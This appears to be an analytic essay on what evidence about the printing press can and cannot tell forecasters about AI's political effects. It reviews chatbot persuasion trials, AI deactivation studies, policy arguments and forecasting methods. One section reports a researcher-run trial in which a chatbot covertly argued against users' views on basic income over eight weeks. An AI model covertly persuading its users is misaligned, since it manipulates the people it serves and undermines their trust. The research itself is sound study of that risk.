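A sizable minority of Americans say they use AI for politics or expect to, but political use makes up a small share of chatbot conversations. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21 percent of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Using Anthropic's data, Velez and colleagues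 report that only 0.51 percent of US conversations with the company's chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. In about one in 10,000 conversations, the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all of the 21 percent had one conversation like those in the presidential trial, that every chatbot favoured the same candidate, and that a third of a 3-point effect lasted until election day. The average shift across all adults would be

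0.21 × 3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.2 points on the 100-point scale.

Most chatbots do not try to win votes for one candidate, so the shift from single conversations would probably be smaller. Repeated conversations could make it larger. Even a 0.2-point shift might matter in a very close election, but it is far smaller than the effect in the trial.

A chatbot may also be less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Participants in the presidential trial knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so secrecy does not explain its effects. But they had agreed to the conversation, whereas a voter at home could end it.

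### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The trial by Velez and colleagues comes closest to ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly selected some of the voters for hidden persuasion. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against these voters' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

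This happened less often than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of these users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone, and by the end 60 percent had seen one. Even then, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations.

To estimate the effect on people the arguments reached, the researchers used the same kind of division as in the example of the block. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was

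0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still about a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments does not explain the whole gap. The hidden messages were also brief. The median number of words naming basic income per conversation was 54, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap in the headline result. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many hidden messages had appeared days or weeks before the final survey. If about 40 percent of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the British trial, the effect would fall to about 0.14, or twice that of hidden persuasion per person reached. The title's "little effect" is still a fair description of hidden persuasion.

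The effect on votes is also uncertain. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The trial rules out a shift as large as the 21 points from an open conversation, but it doesn't rule out a 3-point shift, which could decide many elections. Users who received the hidden arguments were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it, which would make a longer campaign harder to sustain.

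### Taking AI away, and randomising whole towns

Persuasion trials test a particular message. To measure the effect of using AI at all, researchers can pay people to stop, as they did with Facebook. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Their software blocked more than thirty assistants, which largely kept participants from switching to another product, a problem that weakens studies of outages and national blocks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group.

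The published results concern social life and well-being, but the same design could measure political knowledge, trust or turnout. The standard error for loneliness was about 0.05. With similar precision per participant, a trial would need many more people, roughly 10,000, for a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 from hidden persuasion. It would also miss anyone unwilling to give up AI for the experiment's payment of $40 a week, and those people may depend on AI most.

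Like the Facebook experiments, these trials miss effects that spread beyond the individual user. To capture some of those effects, researchers could offer free AI subscriptions and training to everyone in randomly chosen towns, then compare turnout and election results with those in other towns. People in the other towns could still use free chatbots, so the researchers would first have to check that the offer had changed how much people used AI.

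## Which findings about printing can inform forecasts about AI

Experiments on whole towns would take years, but governments are writing rules for AI now. Many writers on those rules cite the printing press because it is the best-known information technology that preceded a political upheaval. They draw very different conclusions from it, and some of their premises conflict with the evidence on printing.

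### What people infer from the press

In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws on the history of printing to argue that governments should regulate the effects of AI and not the technology. He reasons that nobody could control printing because anyone could copy Gutenberg's design, and that AI is spreading in the same way through open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. His historical model for such regulation is Pope Leo X, who in 1515 forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval.

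The premise about printing is partly wrong, because printers kept the method of casting type secret for decades. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press, although Wheeler writes that every major European city had its own printers within half a century. Regulating AI's effects may still be the best policy, but the early history of printing is poor evidence for it.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Wheeler, who wants governments to create new expert agencies. Dickinson argues that new technologies, from the press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protected established firms and discouraged experiments. Dickinson concludes that the future needs protection from the law. This pattern could support a forecast only if the cases included both technologies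 that lawmakers feared too much and technologies that did serious harm because rules came late.

Others use the press to predict upheaval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond assumes that AI will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press", which he argues led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state, although it was only an information technology. He also argues that institutions depend on the costs of finding information, striking bargains and enforcing rules, and that AI will change those costs far more than the internet did. If governments adapt slowly, he expects them to break up or lose many of their functions to private companies.

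Hammond's main historical example is the English Civil War. In an earlier part of *AI and Leviathan*, he notes that the war came just as the output of English presses was taking off. He dates the collapse of Parliament's control over the press to 1643, but in 1641 Parliament had already abolished the royal court that enforced censorship, and the fighting had begun in 1642. The political crisis therefore helped to free the presses and caused some of the surge in printing. Hammond also doesn't compare England with a similar country that had little printing.

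Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make states despotic by improving surveillance, or weaken them by giving private groups comparable power. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Because the argument allows both outcomes, it can be used to warn of instability but not to predict which way a country will go.

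The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* distinguishes technologies that centralise information from those that decentralise it. Contrary to Hammond's forecast, it suggests that a handful of AI systems may be restoring a shared view of reality that social media broke up. The two forecasts cannot both be right for the same country, and the history of printing does not show which is more likely.

The most careful general argument is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that the history of writing, print, markets and bureaucracies is a better guide to AI than speculation about superintelligent agents. Its premise is that large models, like those earlier technologies, let people use and reorganise information that others have accumulated, and it observes that many of the earlier technologies transformed societies. The paper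 does not predict that AI will matter as much as print, and it notes that a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have limited effects.

Their argument also depends on the premise that large models are not agents. That premise is more accurate for a chatbot explaining a tax law than for the AI agents of late 2026, which browse websites, write and run software, and send messages with little supervision. If a campaign tells an agent to find sympathetic voters and contact each of them, the agent does work that preachers and pamphlet sellers still had to do after the printing press arrived.

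Dittmar and Seabold have themselves compared early printing with modern media. Their 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, *Can technology alone drive social change?*, opens with the use of social media in the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. Their premise is that competition among printers helped to spread the Reformation, especially in cities under feudal lords. They conclude that openness and competition in the media are crucial today too, and may matter most where people have little political freedom. In a later article for the LSE, they are more cautious, concluding only that the interaction between technology and competition "may have considerable implications" when a few firms dominate.

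When Dittmar suggested to a journalist that today's political turmoil may echo the early competition among printers, two scholars objected. In Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism*, the sociologist Paul Starr warns against technological determinism and says the research leaves out censorship, guilds, intellectual property and literacy. This criticism is partly unfair, since Dittmar and Seabold compared cities with different political rules and noted that printing fell outside guild regulation. But the factors Starr lists are very important when applying their result to a modern country. The historian Margaret O'Mara adds that public faith in institutions was already low both in Gutenberg's time and today. If she is right, a new medium should cause the most turbulence where trust has already fallen.

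### When an estimate can move to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied when researchers have a "license" to carry a causal effect from one population to another. Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment helps 10 percent of people under 50 and 2 percent of older people, and three-quarters of the people in Los Angeles are under 50. The average effect there is 8 percentage points. If half of New Yorkers are under 50, the predicted effect in New York is

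0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points.

This calculation is correct only if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities. It can also fail if researchers measure the wrong characteristic. Suppose they recorded how well people speak English instead of their ages, and New Yorkers of every age speak it better. Even if the two cities had the same mix of ages, they would differ in language skills, and reweighting the results by those skills would introduce an error where none existed. Researchers therefore need to know why two populations differ, as well as how much.

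Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might work differently in the new place. Researchers can use the old study to predict an effect in the new place if they can calculate it from the unmarked mechanisms and data they can collect there. If they have to mark every mechanism, they can't learn anything about the new place from the old study.

In a causal diagram for printing, cheaper texts would lead to more readers, some readers would convert, and the town council would give in to the converts. Rubin's estimate is for the combined effect of these steps. Nobody has measured the steps separately, so a forecaster who thinks that AI changes only one of them cannot adjust the estimate to match.

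*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why a single historical case is a weak basis for this kind of calculation. In one application, the paper uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia. It describes the differences in lending conditions between countries with nine variables. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, which is too few to estimate the separate influence of each variable. Recruiting more borrowers in the same countries would make each country's result more precise, but it would not add a comparison.

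A simplified version of their arithmetic applies to media. Suppose that a medium's political effect depends only on whether information was scarce beforehand and whether suppliers compete. In a country with neither feature, the effect is 2 points. In a country with both, it is 14. The two features together add 12 points, but researchers cannot tell from the data how much each contributes. For a country with competition and plentiful information, the effect could therefore be almost anything. If researchers assume that neither feature changes the effect by more than 10 points, competition must add between 2 and 10, so the effect must lie between 4 and 12, but this range depends mostly on the assumption.

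Researchers can compare early printing towns that differed in features such as the number of printers or political freedom, but they cannot make such comparisons for features that all the towns shared. No press could write its own text or answer a reader's question, and none became available to a whole continent within months. These are among the main ways in which AI differs from print, and records from more German towns would not show how much they matter.

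### How well analogies forecast

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested whether reasoning from similar cases helps experts predict decisions in conflicts. Across eight conflicts, experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while those who followed a fixed procedure for comparing cases were right 46 percent of the time. Green describes the procedure in *Structured analogies in forecasting*. Experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast, so the experts cannot adjust the result to fit their hunches.

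Experts who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. This does not prove that a second analogy raises accuracy, because people who can think of several may know more. Nobody has direct experience of the fifteenth century, and most arguments from the printing press use only that one case. The experts' task was also easier than forecasting AI's political effects, because they were forecasting conflicts with known participants and a decision that somebody had to make.

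In related research on conflicts, experts' confidence in their forecasts was a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 percent. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 68 high-confidence and 35 low-confidence forecasts, but there is no sign that the confident forecasts were more accurate.

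The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, recommends starting a forecast by asking how often each outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The resulting estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster includes. A forecaster who lists twelve communication technologies and finds that three preceded major political upheavals would start at 25 percent, while one who lists only the printing press would start at 100 percent.

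Green and Armstrong's later work shows that a formal procedure does not remove this difficulty. They applied structured analogies to global warming, describing the subject as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In a 2013 blog post, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing a subject as an alarm encourages people to compare it with other alarms, including false ones, before they have looked at the physical evidence. Describing AI as "the new printing press" similarly encourages them to compare it with revolutions.

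Some forecasters use the press only as a benchmark for the size of AI's effects. In a survey described by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), experts gave a 32 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the press or the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the institute asked again nine months later, both experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts had shifted towards higher levels of impact. Experts still thought it most likely that AI would rank with electricity. These forecasts don't address whether AI will strengthen or weaken governments.

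### How AI differs from the press

The table compares the conditions that matter most for carrying the findings over.

| Condition | Early printing | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information beforehand | Books were expensive, and perhaps 30 percent of townspeople could read | Most users already had search engines, news sites and social media |
| Speed of adoption | 11 percent of historic cities had a press after 50 years | Most people with an internet connection can try a new chatbot soon after its release |
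| Suppliers | Many local firms, with a median of two in German-speaking printing cities before 1517 | A few companies provide the leading chatbots, alongside many open models |
| What the technology does | Copies what an author has written | Writes, replies to each user and carries out tasks |
| Control by the state | Strict in some towns and weak in others | Governments can act against a few large suppliers, but users can often evade a block |

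Because information is less scarce now than it was in the early days of printing, AI will probably change less for a well-informed voter than a pamphlet changed for a townsman who had heard only sermons. But people whose government censors the news may learn a great deal from a foreign chatbot, if they can reach it.

Fast adoption gives governments less time to react. The earlier Brookings paper *History's message about regulating AI* notes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which gave laws and customs time to adapt. Rulers had decades to get used to printing before Luther, but many still did not foresee its effects.

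Concentration is harder to judge because a count of models does not show how many people use each one. Wheeler cites an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source generative models on GitHub. That could mean far more competition than any printing town had, but if most people ask the same few chatbots, the market may in practice be closer to a town with one printer.

The most basic difference is that AI can write and act, while a press only copied what people had written. An AI system can draft an argument, adapt it to each reader and answer objections, and in written conversations it persuades people better than expert debaters do. Estimates of printing's effects don't include this kind of persuasion. It could make AI's influence much larger than print's, or smaller if it leads people to distrust what they read.

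### The findings one by one

**Local growth.** Dittmar's estimate of city growth would apply to AI only if knowledge stayed close to the machines that produce it, as it did when books were costly to move. A chatbot gives the same answer in a village as in a capital, so the estimate is no use for predicting which cities will benefit most from AI. Cities where firms know how to use AI may still grow faster, but studies of computers and broadband are a better source of evidence on that.

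Printing's effect on professors' pay could reverse with AI. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker, according to Dittmar and Seabold's article for the LSE. Professors' pay then rose sharply, especially in scientific subjects. Axios reports that by the early 1500s they earned seven times as much as skilled workers. Printing gave scholars a far larger audience while their knowledge stayed scarce. Both technologies made information cheaper, but AI supplies some of the scholars' knowledge itself, so it could reduce what people will pay an expert.

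**Religious change.** Even if Rubin's estimates are right, a close modern parallel would need widespread anger at a powerful institution, a clear alternative to it, and many local authorities with the power to choose between them. Few modern states let each town choose its own constitution or church. The finding is more relevant to organisations whose branches can leave, such as federations, parties and churches, than to a national government that controls its own police. Forecasters can use it to decide where in those organisations to look for a split, but not to estimate how likely one is.

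The finding that competition affected what printers published carries over best to AI. In Dittmar and Seabold's account, a town's only printer avoided offending the council, while competing printers looked for something different to sell. Neither motive depends on printing technology. AI companies also sell to governments and need their permission to operate, and several of them compete for the same users. Evidence on later media also suggests that control over content shapes political effects.

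For the explanation to apply to AI, companies would still have to compete by offering different political content, rather than by making their models cheaper or better at programming, and users who dislike one chatbot's answers would have to be able to switch easily. The variety of political views may also depend less on the number of suppliers with AI, because one company can offer each user a different view, whereas a sixteenth-century reader needed a second printer. Researchers could test the explanation now by asking rival chatbots the same political questions before and after one of the companies wins a large government contract.

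**Personal networks.** Students and letter-writers seem to have helped persuade towns to adopt the Reformation after pamphlets had spread its ideas. This finding would apply to AI if people still want to hear from someone they know before they take a political risk. That is a reasonable assumption for an illegal protest, which is dangerous to join alone, but less so for small acts such as signing a petition, which chatbots have persuaded people to do in trials. Forecasters should therefore expect AI to affect opinions and low-risk acts sooner than dangerous acts, and should treat evidence about opinions and low-risk acts as weak evidence about dangerous ones.

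**Persecution.** The link between printed manuals and witch trials is too weak to provide a number for AI forecasts. The history does suggest that how officials might use AI is a better question than how many people will see hateful material. Kramer's book was dangerous because it gave a procedure to judges who had the power to kill. The nearest modern equivalent would be an AI tool that police or other officials use to identify suspects. Whether such a tool led to persecution would depend on the courts, the quality of its evidence and the rights of the accused, none of which the printing data measure in a usable way.

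**Censorship.** The Catholic indexes reduced the printing of forbidden authors without ending it. A similar partial effect is plausible for AI where a government can pressure one supplier but users can find another. The effect may differ in size, because a few companies may be easier to control than hundreds of printers and people may not notice the censorship. A reader in 1560 could look up the names on the index, but someone using a chatbot cannot see which answers the company has removed.

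New technologies can take decades to have large effects. Printing had existed for about 67 years when Luther issued his theses. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that steam power brought large gains only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy and firms had to reorganise to use it. Computing brought gains faster than steam did, and Kishtainy expects AI to be faster still.

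Forecasters should not apply printing's 67-year delay to AI, since most of it came from training printers, building presses and waiting for prices to fall. But parties, courts and schools still need time to change how they work, so effects that depend on them could take much longer than the spread of chatbots. A few calm years after a technology appears are therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. The delay also limits what anyone can foresee. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis told a World Economic Forum podcast that printed books in 1480 still looked handwritten, without title pages or page numbers, so an observer would have had no sense of what people would later do with them.

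### A gap of 29 points in two different worlds

Forecasts about AI usually concern a whole country, so they face the same difficulty as the claim about printing's share of city growth: a gap between towns does not reveal the total. Take an invented set of 290 towns, 100 with a press and 190 without. By the end of the century, 59 percent of the press towns and 30 percent of the others have turned Protestant. The gap is 29 points, the same as Rubin's instrumental estimate for 1600, and the towns are otherwise so similar that the press caused all of it. The total number of Protestant towns is

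0.59 × 100 + 0.30 × 190 = 116.

Suppose that without printing, 40 percent of towns in both groups would have turned Protestant, for the same total of 116. Suppose also that once printing existed, preachers moved to towns with a press, where they could publish, and the towns they left stayed Catholic. Printing would then have changed which towns converted, but not how many.

In another hypothetical case, only 29 towns, or 10 percent, would have become Protestant without printing. Pamphlets persuade many people in towns with presses, and travellers carry some pamphlets to towns without presses, so more towns of both kinds convert. Printing quadruples the number of Protestant towns.

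| | Without printing | With printing | Gap between groups with printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions move between towns | 116 towns | 116 towns | 29 points |
| Conversions rise everywhere | 29 towns | 116 towns | 29 points |

A researcher who visited both worlds in 1600 would collect the same data in each. Larger samples and better instruments would not help, because the worlds differ only in what would have happened without printing. To tell them apart, the researcher would need evidence from outside the comparison, such as data from a similar region that printing never reached, or records that follow preachers and pamphlets from town to town.

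The same problem affects forecasts about AI. Suppose a good study finds that a new party has more support in towns where more people use chatbots. The party may have gained votes nationally, or it may have moved its campaign to those towns and lost votes elsewhere. National results would show whether its total vote had risen, but not how much it would have risen without AI.

### How far one case should move a forecast

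Evidence can change the probability of a forecast even if it doesn't provide a numerical estimate. For example, a forecaster might give a 10 percent chance that AI will help bring down a major political institution in a large democracy by 2040. That depends partly on whether cheap communication generally weakens institutions, and if it does, the effect should also have appeared after Gutenberg. A forecaster who judges the evidence on printing to be 1.5 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false should raise the probability to about 14 percent.

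A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives

(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5 = 1 ÷ 6.

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1 in 7, or about 14 percent. To raise the probability from 10 percent to 50, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false.

A ratio that high is hard to justify. People discuss the press because dramatic events followed it, and they would have found some such case even if most new media had little effect on politics. If the chance of finding a famous example is 95 percent when new media generally weaken institutions and 90 percent when they do not, the ratio is only about 1.06. The forecast then barely moves from 10 percent.

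Doubts about the estimates reduce the ratio too. Suppose that a reliable finding about printing would have a 60 percent chance of appearing if the forecast is true and 20 percent if it is false, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the method is faulty, in which case it would produce the same finding 40 percent of the time regardless. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40) ÷ (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40) ≈ 1.7.

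The forecast then rises to 16 percent, compared with 25 percent if the method were certainly sound. Further studies of the Reformation can reduce doubt about the method, but they add no new cases. A forecaster who treated ten of them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would go from 10 percent to 86 percent based on a single historical episode.

People who give the analogy more weight can reply that the press is one of several relevant cases. Farrell and colleagues group it with writing, markets and bureaucracies, and other media such as radio could be added. Four independent cases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the forecast from 10 to 36 percent. They can add that a forecaster who refuses to use history falls back on unaided judgement, which did little better than chance in Green and Armstrong's tests.

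The answer is strong if the cases are independent and the list includes technologies that changed little. Both conditions are hard to meet. Print and bureaucracy developed together in the same European states, so they may count as little more than one case. If the four cases provide only as much information as two independent ones, the forecast rises to 20 percent. Adding media that came and went without a political crisis would lower it.

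The reply is more convincing for a narrower forecast, such as that AI's political effects will differ between countries depending on who controls the models' output. Evidence from printing, German radio and the mobile internet supports this forecast under very different governments, and the data are better for the later cases. A forecaster could reasonably put its probability well above 14 percent, but mostly because of the evidence from radio and the internet.
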